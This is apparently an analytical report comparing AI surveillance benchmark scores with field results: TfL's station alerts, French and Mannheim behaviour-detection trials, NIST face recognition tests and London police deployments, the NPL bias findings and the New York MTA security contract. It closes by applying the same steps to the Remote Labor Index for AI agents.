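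TfL wanted to detect aggression but didn't have enough training data, so the system looked for raised arms instead. This gave staff a way to call for help without a radio, but it was a poor substitute for detecting violence. The Comité d'évaluation notes in its survey of other countries that passengers sometimes set off the alert just by lifting an arm.

Supervisors could mark each alert "valid, action required", "valid, no action required" or "invalid". The French committee makes the same distinction between technical and operational errors. Totals for all three categories would have been informative, but TfL reports only that 1% of alerts were invalid.

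The true false alarm rate was probably higher than 1%. Staff acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts, and the system closed the others automatically after an hour. The 1% is also hard to reconcile with the record of the bike and scooter detector, which TfL says produced high numbers of false alerts. Staff acknowledged 63% of the 720 alerts in the crime and antisocial behaviour group, or about 454. Since 644 of the 720 were for bikes and scooters, staff must have acknowledged at least 378 of those. Yet 1% of all 19,000 alerts is only 190. Supervisors probably marked many errors as valid, or closed them without much thought.

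Staff also used the system less as the year went on. TfL had agreed with the unions that using it would be voluntary, and 25 supervisors and managers did so. Some checked it on every shift, while others worked at the station too rarely to remember their login details, and a few refused to use it. Staff acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which covered behaviour linked to suicide attempts. Any estimate of what such a system prevents has to allow for unread alerts.

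Over 300 alerts led a supervisor to make an announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line. If all of these came from the 2,194 yellow-line alerts, about one in seven yellow-line alerts was useful, a far better ratio than in the Paris metro. Less serious alarms can be worth acting on when the response is only a short announcement.

TfL also looked for misses, which most French operators did not. Its team watched hours of recordings, noted fare evaders the software had missed and used those cases to retrain it. Alerts then rose sharply, so the earlier model must have missed a lot. TfL didn't publish the miss rate before or after retraining. The extra detections also didn't lead to prosecutions of repeat offenders. In a second phase, inspectors needed written reports from station staff to build a case, and received only a handful.

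Some misses were caused by outages rather than by the models. The system went down at various times because of a power cut, a broken graphics processor and a SIM card that had used up its data. Before the launch, it failed daily for several weeks because the video arrived in bursts, with about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000. TfL noticed some of these failures only when expected alerts didn't appear, and later introduced reports on whether each camera was online. A low alarm count can therefore be the result of a quiet station, a high threshold or a computer that has stopped working.

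### Was the order of difficulty right?

NIST's tests were a poor guide to how many alarms an operator would get, but a better guide to which tasks would be difficult. In the Gatwick test of 2008, movement the wrong way through a door was the second-easiest of ten events to detect. In Paris, the police recorded 21 wrong-way alarms during the Paralympics, none of them false. Abandoned packages were one of the two hardest activities to detect in the hidden-video test of 2020, and abandoned objects had by far the lowest precision of the three event types that RATP counted.

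The reasons for the errors also fit, since the French systems had trouble connecting a bag with its owner. They missed owners who were sitting down, whose clothes matched the floor or whose legs were behind the luggage. They also treated some bags as attended because a stranger had stopped beside them. The law made it harder to identify owners by barring the software from matching people by their clothing. The systems usually detected personal luggage correctly when the area around it was empty, which might explain why TfL found its unattended-item alerts promising at a small station outside central London. With only 76 alerts, some of them simulated, and no count of misses, TfL's result is too weak to contradict the French one.

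However, the agreement covers only two tasks. NIST's tests had no equivalent of the fire and fall alarms, which performed worst in France, or of the intrusion alarms, which produced most of the useful alerts. An operator choosing what to install from these tests would have been right to be cautious about abandoned luggage but would have had no warning about falls. TfL has since moved towards a narrower task. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes a trial of software that looks for people and objects on the rails and ignores trains, at Custom House station on the Docklands Light Railway.

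## Face recognition: benchmark gains and street deployments compared

The French and London trials shared only two tasks with NIST's tests of surveillance video, too few to show whether better scores lead to better alarms. Face recognition allows a fuller comparison because NIST has tested it on images withheld from developers since 2002, and British police have tried it on the street for about ten years. The seventh step in judging a benchmark is to find a task with both kinds of record and see how closely the field results followed the benchmark scores.

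### How a watchlist search works

British police usually mount the cameras on a van and point them at a stretch of pavement. The software finds each face in the video, turns it into a vector and compares it with every photograph on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Very few of the people who walk past are on the list, so this is an open-set search. If the best match scores above the operating threshold, nearby officers get an alert. They compare the picture with the person and decide whether to speak to them.

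Police and critics often quote different false alert rates. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in London and received 2,077 alerts, ten of them false.

False alerts per face scanned: 10 / 3,147,436 = 0.0003%

False alerts per alert: 10 / 2,077 = 0.5%

The first rate measures the risk to a passer-by, and an officer can use the second to judge how far to trust an alert. The two can give opposite impressions because wanted people are rare in a crowd.

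### NIST's tests on photographs

NIST's main test searches police mugshots against a gallery of other mugshots. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan, 2014) reports on software submitted in 2013. NIST repeated the test exactly in 2018, with 1.6 million people in the gallery. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) compares the best results from the two years.

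| Error | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person missed at a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The strict threshold allows a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery. Errors fell about 18-fold for ranking but only sixfold at this threshold, the measure that matters for a watchlist. The difference was larger with 12 million people enrolled. Microsoft's software failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches but missed 15.8% at the strict threshold, because many correct matches scored too low.

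Progress continued after 2018. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC, the Japanese company whose NeoFace software the Metropolitan Police use, a miss rate of 0.15% at the same false match rate. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* puts NEC's error rate at 0.07% in 2025, with 12 million people enrolled. In August 2026, its competitor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These later figures come from different tests and settings, so only the 2013 and 2018 results are strictly comparable.

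NIST (2020) itself cautioned that such low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots, taken with the subject's cooperation and an attendant present.

### NIST's tests on video

People walking past a camera look down, turn away and block one another from view, so NIST runs a separate video test in which actors walk through places such as a concourse or a sports arena. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best software of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

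| Scene | People enrolled | False matches allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The concourse footage, which is much like a station's, is the closest to a street deployment. Misses there fell sevenfold, at a setting that allowed about one false match every five hours of video. However, each figure is the best result from any developer, and a buyer gets only one product. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) reports that in 2015, miss rates on ceiling-mounted professional cameras ranged from 20% to over 90%, depending on the product.

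### The early street trials

The first large deployments went badly. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93%) were false. The force partly blamed poor watchlist photographs supplied by other agencies.

Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex reviewed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could assess, only eight, or 19%, led to a verified correct match. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, stopped 14 people who turned out not to be the ones sought, and lost four in the crowd. The force preferred to report its errors per face scanned, about one in 1,000. Both figures fairly described the same system, but an officer could have learned only from the 19% figure that most alerts were wrong.

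German federal police tested three systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018, with about 300 volunteers on the watchlist. The volunteers carried transponders, so the police could count misses as well as false alarms. The interior ministry reported that the systems found over 80% of volunteers, with false alarms for less than 0.1% of passers-by, and called the test a success. About 90,000 people used the station each day, so a rate of 0.1% would have meant about 90 false alarms a day.

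In 2017, the latest mugshot results available from the table above were those for 2013. The miss rate was 9.7% even at the strict threshold, so anyone relying on those results would have expected better than this. The video test from the same period was a much better guide. Its best miss rate on a concourse was 35%, close to the 28% that Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, gives for earlier versions of NeoFace on the street.

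### London since 2024

South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may come from very few alerts, since seven false ones out of eight would give 87.5%.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026, all at a threshold of 0.64. A few rows contain errors, so the totals below are approximate.

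| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False, per alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 3.15 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 962 |
| January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.6% | about 1,500 |

The 2026 list also has about 50 alerts marked "true" but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was. Even if all of these were false, the share of false alerts would be just over 2%. The improvement since 2019 is therefore too large to result from how the force counts alerts.

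A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. Some people are on the watchlist because a court has restricted what they may do, and officers only check that they are complying. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that most of the people flagged in 2024–25 were not wanted for arrest, which is consistent with 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police also tried cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned, 173 arrests and one false alert across 24 operations. The force's own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. Comparing crime in one area before and after can't show that the cameras caused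 the fall.

### What the street figures leave out

Like most field records, the London figures don't count misses. To measure them, Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, sent 405 volunteers and hired extras through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The team recorded about 4,000 passes by these participants and later ran the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 images.

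| Threshold | Participants found | False alerts, 178,000 images | Estimated false alerts, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 0.004% |

At the threshold the Metropolitan Police normally use, the software missed about one in five watchlisted people in NPL's test. If the same was true in 2024–25, the 2,067 correct alerts imply that people on the watchlist walked past about 2,600 times and the system missed them about 550 times. The number of misses could be higher, because the test participants were told not to look down at their phones. It could be lower if the live video was clearer than the compressed recordings NPL used.

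Judging by the table, the system would have found roughly 160 more wanted people if the threshold had been lowered to 0.60. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, it would also have produced up to about 440 false alerts instead of ten. The force's choice of a higher threshold is understandable, but the false alert rate of 0.0003% is partly a result of its being willing to miss more wanted people.

### How much came from better software

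NPL's results can be used to estimate roughly how much of the improvement came from software and how much from thresholds. As long as false alerts are rare, they rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so the rates below are all scaled to a watchlist of 10,000 images. The first row is scaled from an assumed watchlist of 3,000, the middle of the range Mansfield gives for the earlier trials.

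| System | False alerts per face | Wanted people found |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier NeoFace, on the street | 0.33% | 72% |
| NeoFace in 2022, threshold 0.60 | 0.017% | 89% |
| London streets in 2026, threshold 0.64 | 0.0002% | Not measured |

Between the first two rows, false alerts fell about 20-fold while the share of people found rose. A higher threshold can reduce false alerts but can't increase the share found, so this was a real improvement, probably due mostly to better software. The 89% depends on adjusted face detection settings; with the original settings it was 85%. On the street, false alerts fell about another 80-fold. Much of that drop probably came from the higher threshold, which also increased misses in NPL's test.

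The test also shows why mugshot scores are much better than street results. Mansfield's team took about 4,000 still photographs of the same participants, including selfies and outdoor snapshots, and searched them against the same large gallery with the same software. The right person came first every time, and only 13 of the correct matches, about 0.3%, scored below a threshold of 0.653. On video, at almost the same threshold, the software missed 21%. Only the images differed, so the gap came from the video, in which subjects moved, faces were smaller, angles were bad and other people got in the way.

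NIST's mugshot test used a strict enough threshold, unlike its test of activity detection. If false matches rise in proportion to gallery size over such a wide range, a false match rate of 0.1% with 12 million people enrolled corresponds to about 0.00015% with a London watchlist of 18,000, which is lower than the rate on London's streets in 2026. A buyer who made this conversion would therefore estimate false alerts reasonably well but greatly underestimate misses.

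Camera placement and crowding explain some of those misses. In Cardiff, extreme heat disabled the cameras, and the replacement recorded smaller faces at worse angles. The software found significantly fewer people until NPL adjusted the software's settings to accept such faces. It found 91% of participants in quieter conditions but 85% when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera. On the busiest day, it found 77% of people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of taller people.

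Better software can make camera placement less critical. In the 2015 video test, lowering the cameras from 2.44 to 1.83 metres cut one product's miss rate from 63% to 43%, but cut the best product's only from 15% to 13%. A longer watchlist also increased misses. At a setting that allowed ten false matches, the best product missed 20% of people on a concourse when the watchlist had 480 people enrolled and 35% when it had 48,000.

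Nobody has isolated the effect of lighting. All five NPL deployments took place on bright, sunny days, so the results provide little evidence of how the cameras perform on a wet evening in January, when the police also use them.

### Eight of the ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing", and the Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant (BBC, *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*). According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, officers didn't stop four of the ten, spoke to the others for under five minutes each, and made no arrests as a result of false alerts.

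Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) cites research by Garbett, a Green member and a critic of the technology, which found that over half the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations. In Thornton Heath, 40% of the population was Black. If the same proportion of people scanned had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, the probability of at least eight of ten false alerts involving Black people would have been about 1%. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if about half or more of the people scanned had been Black.

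The software might not be the only cause of racial differences in false matches. False matches tend to be between people who look alike, so if many people on a watchlist are Black, a Black passer-by is more likely to be falsely matched. But NPL found a difference even with a watchlist balanced by ethnicity and sex. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 participants with false matches were Black, although Black participants made 29% of the passes.

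Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield told MPs the software was biased at low thresholds, but that he believed the police didn't use them. At a threshold of 0.64, his team recorded no false matches for any group. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare at that setting, but it can't show that they are equally rare for every group. With a false alert rate of around one in 300,000 on the street, comparing groups would take millions of passes, and NPL had 4,000. It is fair for the police to say that the risk to any one person is very small, and for critics to say that nobody has shown it to be equal across groups.

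At a match threshold of 0.60, the software found 83% of Black women and 90% of other participants, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Each face recognition product needs its own tests, and a vendor's latest benchmark score does not show how an older version still in use performs. British police also search still images against a national database, using software from the company Cognitec. NPL tested the software and found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The version in use dated from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had updated it several times since, and that NIST had measured improvements.

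### Few errors and no matches at London's stations

British Transport Police began a facial recognition pilot in London railway stations in February 2026. By late June they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. These figures come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which cites the newspaper Metro.

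The pilot and the Metropolitan Police had almost the same rate of false alerts per face, but all of the pilot's alerts were false, compared with 0.6% of the Metropolitan Police's. At the Metropolitan Police's 2026 rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 correct alerts.

The software is an unlikely explanation. British Transport Police use a version of NeoFace and cite NPL's test of it. If the software found 79% of wanted people, as in that test, it would have missed two in a row only about 4% of the time. So either almost nobody on the watchlist walked past, or the system worked much worse on station concourses than on the street. Having volunteers on a test watchlist walk past the cameras, as at Südkreuz, could show which explanation is right.

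The watchlist probably accounts for much of the difference. Transport for London, which supported the trial at its stations, says the list is linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Station passengers also come from a wide area, so fewer of them may be wanted locally.

Results also varied by location in the Metropolitan Police's records, even with the same threshold and nearly the same watchlist. At Leicester Square on 6 August 2026, the cameras scanned 28,189 faces and produced one alert. At Finsbury Park two weeks later, they scanned 8,090 faces and produced 13 alerts, leading to 11 arrests. Both places used the same system, so no benchmark score could have predicted the difference.

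Grother and colleagues at NIST warned in their 2017 video report that a very low chance of encountering anyone on the watchlist is a reason not to deploy, unless missing that person would be disastrous. They also expected reviewers to become bored when real matches were very rare. British Transport Police nevertheless moved the trial into Underground stations in August and extended it until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). More accurate software won't help if almost no one on the watchlist passes the cameras, so before choosing a site, a force could use arrest records and earlier deployments nearby to estimate how many are likely to pass in a day.

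## How long the step from benchmark to deployment took

South Wales Police scanned crowds at a football final in 2017, but the National Physical Laboratory's careful measurement of how many wanted people such a system misses only came out in 2023. Either year could count as the date when live face recognition arrived. The eighth step in judging a benchmark is to estimate when a task will become usable, and it starts with choosing which of three dates to estimate:

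- **First purchase**, when an operator signs a contract or installs the system.
- **First routine use**, when staff rely on it in their ordinary work.
- **First published evidence of adequate performance**, when outsiders can check that its misses and false alarms are low enough for the job.

Operators often bought systems before they had evidence that the systems worked, so a signed contract is weak evidence that a technology works.

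### New York's transit network

In August 2005 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's subway and commuter railways, hired a team led by the defence company Lockheed Martin to build a $212 million electronic security system. The engineering magazine ENR reported that the team would install about 1,000 cameras and 3,000 sensors under a plan to integrate "proven technologies". In the company's announcement (Lockheed Martin, 2005), an executive spoke of "the need for immediate action".

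The contract included "intelligent video", software that analyses the pictures. Noah Shachtman of Wired, quoted in Second Avenue Sagas' *When subway security and MTA technology collide* (2008), described cameras feeding such software as the heart of the programme. Research at the time gave little reason to consider the software proven. Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector, published in 2005, the same year as the contract, made about one false detection per image.

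In April 2008, four months before the whole system was due, the MTA and Lockheed Martin tested 1,400 software elements, and 400 failed. The New York State Comptroller, who tracked the project, described the tested software as managing video, access control and the MTA police's records, so the failures are weak evidence about computer vision. MTA officials decided that only four of the 400 failures had to be fixed before work could continue. Lockheed Martin also had to link the video and access software to the records software, which, according to the consultancy Gartner, nobody had tried before. About 84,000 feet of the subway's fibre-optic cable had also deteriorated early or had breaks in it, so the MTA rented lines from Verizon.

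The comptroller reported that the MTA had also given up on an important part of the intelligent video software because it was hard to adapt to conditions in the transit system. *Walking Away From Security* (Jensen, 2009) reports that MTA officials also complained that the system couldn't detect an unattended backpack or briefcase on a platform. This is believable, since abandoned packages were still among the hardest things to detect in NIST's test 12 years later. The comptroller's reports give no miss rate or false alarm rate, so the case is better evidence of integration trouble than of how accurately the software detected things.

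Lockheed Martin sued the MTA in April 2009, accusing it of failing to provide access to work sites, refusing to cooperate on scheduling and leaving communication rooms in poor condition. The MTA counterclaimed that Lockheed Martin had failed to do its design work, manage its subcontractors, keep to the schedule and maintain the software. The MTA then terminated the contract.

Each side's account has some support. The damaged cable and overheating communication rooms fit Lockheed Martin's complaint that the site wasn't ready. But the MTA's operating agencies said the company's first designs lacked the detail needed for a review. A former New York police commissioner testified at the 2014 trial that the system in many respects "does not function at all", according to Law360's *Lockheed Martin Transportation Security Solutions, an Operating unit of Lockheed Martin Corporation*. A week later,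 the judge criticised both sides for their part in the project.

The court still hasn't decided who was right. In its quarterly report of July 2026, Lockheed Martin said it had been waiting for a decision since December 2014. By then it was claiming about $95 million and the MTA about $190 million, on a contract that had grown to $323 million. The insurers who had guaranteed Lockheed Martin's work concluded that the MTA was wrong to terminate the contract, but they might have had to pay if the termination had been justified.

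The MTA got useful cameras in the meantime. By October 2010, 561 of them at three busy hubs were streaming live video to the city's police. In April 2012 the New York State Comptroller reported that one of the MTA's four operating agencies had a fully working system, that the expected cost had risen from $265 million to $516 million, and that the expected completion date had slipped from August 2008 to June 2014. Anyone estimating a deployment date has to specify the function, because cameras can be in daily use for years before any software reliably analyses their pictures.

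### Behaviour recognition in Mannheim

Police in Mannheim, in south-west Germany, began a project in December 2018 to detect violence automatically. The Fraunhofer IOSB research institute in Karlsruhe develops the software, which turns each person in the picture into a stick figure and looks for movements typical of hitting, kicking or choking. When it finds one, a window opens on an operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to send a patrol.

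The partners in Mannheim's video surveillance project had planned for five years. Near the end of that period, the state government told parliament that the software wasn't ready for the market, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023). Developers used the alarms only to improve the system, while police officers still found incidents by watching the screens. The state had already extended the project to late 2026.

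According to the same answer, the system's results were "very reliable and robust", but nobody kept standardised records of the alarms, so the police couldn't calculate how many were relevant. Without that figure, outsiders can't check the claim of reliability.

By 27 February 2025 the police had connected 40 cameras to the software, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). This was not yet fully routine use, because the police were running a "black monitor", which stays dark until the software raises an alarm, alongside ordinary monitoring. They planned to connect the remaining fixed cameras and then spend 2026 improving the system. The state expects an evaluation with outside scientists in early 2027, more than eight years after the start.

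### What held Mannheim up

The main shortage was training data, as public datasets contain very little footage of the right kind. The only threats in NIST's 2020 test, for example, were theft and abandoned packages. A high score on such a benchmark would have done little to shorten the work in Mannheim.

Real incidents were also too rare to fill the gap quickly. In the first ten months of 2023, Mannheim's operators noticed 552 incidents relevant to the police, or about 1.8 a day across the city. They sent officers at once to 334 of these, and 185 of those involved a suspected crime, or about three every five days. Many of these suspected crimes probably involved no violence.

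So in 2020 the project staged violence instead. It filmed 136 scripted sequences, and police officers later acted out more scenes. As with NIST's actors, someone pretending to throw a punch may move differently from someone who means it. Labelling the movements in each sequence took so long, even with partly automatic tools, that it delayed the project. Developers trained a later model partly on 3D models, which should reduce the need for filming.

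The law also limited what the software could detect. In Baden-Württemberg, the police may automatically analyse only behaviour that suggests a crime. The software in Mannheim therefore isn't allowed to look for people who have collapsed, even if they need urgent help, and a perfect benchmark score for detecting falls wouldn't have changed that. In 2025 the state was considering whether to change the rule.

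A revised contract removes one possible source of delay by letting the Mannheim police pass the software to any police force in Germany and make unlimited copies. Other forces would still need cameras, computers and a suitable law, but they wouldn't have to repeat seven or eight years of development.

### Hamburg's test and Berlin's contract

Hamburg tried the Mannheim software on four cameras at Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. The two answers from Baden-Württemberg give different dates for the test. The 2023 answer gives July 2023 as the start of the pilot, with three months of planning followed by three months of testing, while the 2025 answer places the test in 2024. Any lag calculated from the Hamburg test could therefore be wrong by several months.

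The field test was meant to check whether models trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere without further training, so it was in effect a cross-dataset test. The figures come from experts at a hearing in Berlin's parliament on 1 June 2026 (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026).

| Speaker | Alarms in three months | Relevant to police |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp Knopp, Chemnitz University of Technology | More than 1,000 with no criminal relevance | 11 incidents, and one suspected crime |
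| Matthias Marx, Chaos Computer Club | 1,400 in total | 11 |

The two versions are compatible, but Knopp warned that the Hamburg police, who collected the data, didn't consider it very valid. If Marx's total is right, about one alarm in 127 was relevant, close to the one in 150 worth passing on in the Paris metro. Four cameras would have raised about 15 alarms a day in total, or roughly four each, which is 11 times the metro's rate per camera. One operator could check 15 alarms a day, but hundreds of cameras at the same rate would need a team.

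Police officers told Knopp's team that some errors occurred when the software classified hugs as choking or reacted to children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground. Homeless people often lie down at Hansaplatz, so alarms about people lying down would affect them more than others. Markus Müller, one of the system's developers, told the hearing that it detects only hitting, kicking and choking, not unusual behaviour in general. Both accounts can be true, since a system trained to detect kicks can easily react to someone kicking a football.

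Baden-Württemberg's government called the Hamburg test successful. Of 1,400 alarms, 11 were relevant, which would be a poor result for a finished product, so the government may have meant that the software ran at a new site. Nobody reported how many assaults the software missed. Hamburg then changed its law, bought equipment and planned further testing until September 2026.

Marx used a busy square in Berlin to show how much better the software would have to be. He had read in the press that the city wanted no more than a quarter of alarms to be false, and he assumed 100,000 harmless scenes and at least 100 real incidents a day. If the software found all 100, it could raise only 33 false alarms a day, or one for every 3,000 harmless scenes. The limit may need to be even stricter. If the square had two incidents a day, about as many as operators noticed in all of Mannheim, the software could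 raise only one false alarm for every 150,000 harmless scenes. Operators surely miss some incidents, but they would have to miss 98% for Marx's figure of 100 to be right.

The police's chief digital officer told the hearing that Berlin had already awarded the contract for a system in its high-crime areas to the German company adesso. Two members of parliament asked why Berlin needed a pilot when other cities had already tested the technology. But Mannheim's evaluation wasn't due until the following year, and Hamburg's figures gave little reason to skip a trial. Even a good result in Mannheim wouldn't show that Berlin's system works if adesso supplies different software, so Berlin needs its own counts of false alarms and misses.

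### How France voted on an extension

In France, legal permission for the experiment with automatic alarms ran out on 31 March 2025, before the evidence was clear. Parliament voted that month to extend the experiment into 2027 through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council removed the extension in April because it was too remote from the original bill.

The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the Senate approved the bill in June 2025. None of this depended on a new measurement of accuracy. A forecast based on benchmark scores would have missed the interruption, but someone following the parliamentary timetable could have anticipated the deadline.

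### Patents and costs as clues to the date

Without good field data, a forecaster might look at patents. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues analysed papers from a leading computer vision conference and the patents that cite them. They found that the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and that most of the papers and patents they examined dealt with capturing human bodies or body parts.

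The patents are strong evidence that surveillance draws on mainstream vision research and that inventors pick up new methods. They are much weaker evidence of when those methods were deployed, because a company can patent a method it never sells, or sell it long before anyone shows that it works. The growth of the field also explains some of the increase. Patents can help estimate when companies became interested in a task, which is usually before the first purchase.

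Cost can hold back the deployment of a system that is accurate enough. *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), compared the cost of building and running vision systems with the wages they would save in US businesses. Of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do, only 23% went to tasks that were worth automating at the prices of the time. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. That work costs about $14,000 a year, too little to justify a custom system.

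The comparison works less well for surveillance because often nobody is watching most of the screens, so having software watch them saves no wages. The benefit is finding an intruder or a lost child sooner, and its value depends on how often that happens. SNCF's €34,000 per intervention would be cheap for preventing a death on the tracks but expensive for moving someone off a platform edge. Sharing a system among many sites lowers the cost per site, so Mannheim's free copies could matter as much to other cities as a few extra points of accuracy.

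### Estimating the lag

The table gives the earliest dates from the British, French, German and US cases. "By" before a date means the event may have happened earlier, since companies don't always announce their first customers.

| Task | First public test | First purchase or installation | First routine use | First evidence of adequate performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people in a forbidden zone | 2005, on photographs | By 2024 | By 2024, in a trial | 2025, for false alarms only |
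| Alarm for walking the wrong way | 2008 | By 2014 | By 2014 | About 2014, from the developers |
| Alarm for abandoned objects | 2008 | 2005, in New York | By 2024, in a trial | None yet |
| Alarm for violence | Unclear | 2018, as a development project | Partial by 2025 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Re-ID search of recordings | 2007 | Between 2007 and 2025 | By 2025 | Small staged trials in 2013, none for a product on sale |
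| Live face recognition | 2002 on photographs, by 2015 on video | By 2017 | Between 2020 and 2024 | 2023 |

The wrong-way alarm, which had an unusually easy task, took about six years to go from its first public test to good results at an airport. Face recognition took 21 years counting from NIST's first test on photographs, but only about eight counting from the 2015 video test, which was much closer to recognizing faces on the street. A forecaster would do better to measure from the test that most resembles the job, because starting from an earlier, less similar test overstates the lag.

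The estimate should also include unfinished cases. Re-ID has gone 19 years since its first well-known benchmark without published accuracy figures for a product like Veritone's, and abandoned-object alarms remain an unfinished case 18 years after the Gatwick test. These lags are minimums, and leaving them out would make the average too short because the slowest technologies are the most likely to be unfinished.

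An operator can also compare a vendor's schedule with those of earlier projects. New York planned for three years and by 2012 expected to need nearly nine, about 2.9 times as long. Mannheim planned for five years and extended to eight, 1.6 times as long. At those ratios, a new kind of alarm promised in three years would take roughly five to nine. Two projects are too few for a precise forecast. Both were also unusually ambitious, so a proven alarm on existing cameras should take much less time.

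The operator can narrow the range by finding out what work is left. Better models could shorten the training that took so long in Mannheim, but not cable repairs or changes to a police law. The operator should ask the vendor for separate dates for data collection, integration, legal approval and a trial that counts misses, and find out which can run at the same time. A schedule that ends with installation leaves out the time needed to show that the system works.

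## Judging current AI evaluations by the same steps

Surveillance software does one job on one set of cameras, while a general-purpose AI model can write a program in the morning and draw a floor plan in the afternoon. Companies still advertise such models by their benchmark scores, and the same eight steps can be used to judge them:

1. Restate the score in the user's own units, such as alarms, hours or money.
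2. Look for results from the same system on other data or with other equipment.
3. Check which errors the metric counts.
4. List the benchmark's favourable conditions and remove them one at a time.
5. Find a test on material that the developers have never seen.
6. Find a field trial, and work out what each of its figures counts.
7. Compare the task with an older one that has both a benchmark record and a field record.
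8. Estimate when the task will become usable, starting from the test that most resembles the job.

The Remote Labor Index is a good benchmark to try these steps on because its makers worked hard to copy real jobs and its scores have risen very fast.

### From six projects to 99

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to measure how often an AI agent can do a freelancer's job. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them past work that freelancers sold to the researchers. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is to make sound effects for a video game. Each comes with a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project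 took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached 15.8% less than a year later. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the sampling error is about six points either way, which is small compared with the 39-point rise from Manus to Claude Fable 5.2.

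### What a client would save

Suppose a client has 100 projects, each worth $200, and gives all of them to an AI agent first. Someone checks every result, and a professional redoes the ones that fail. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, which would cost $9.50 at an assumed $50 an hour.

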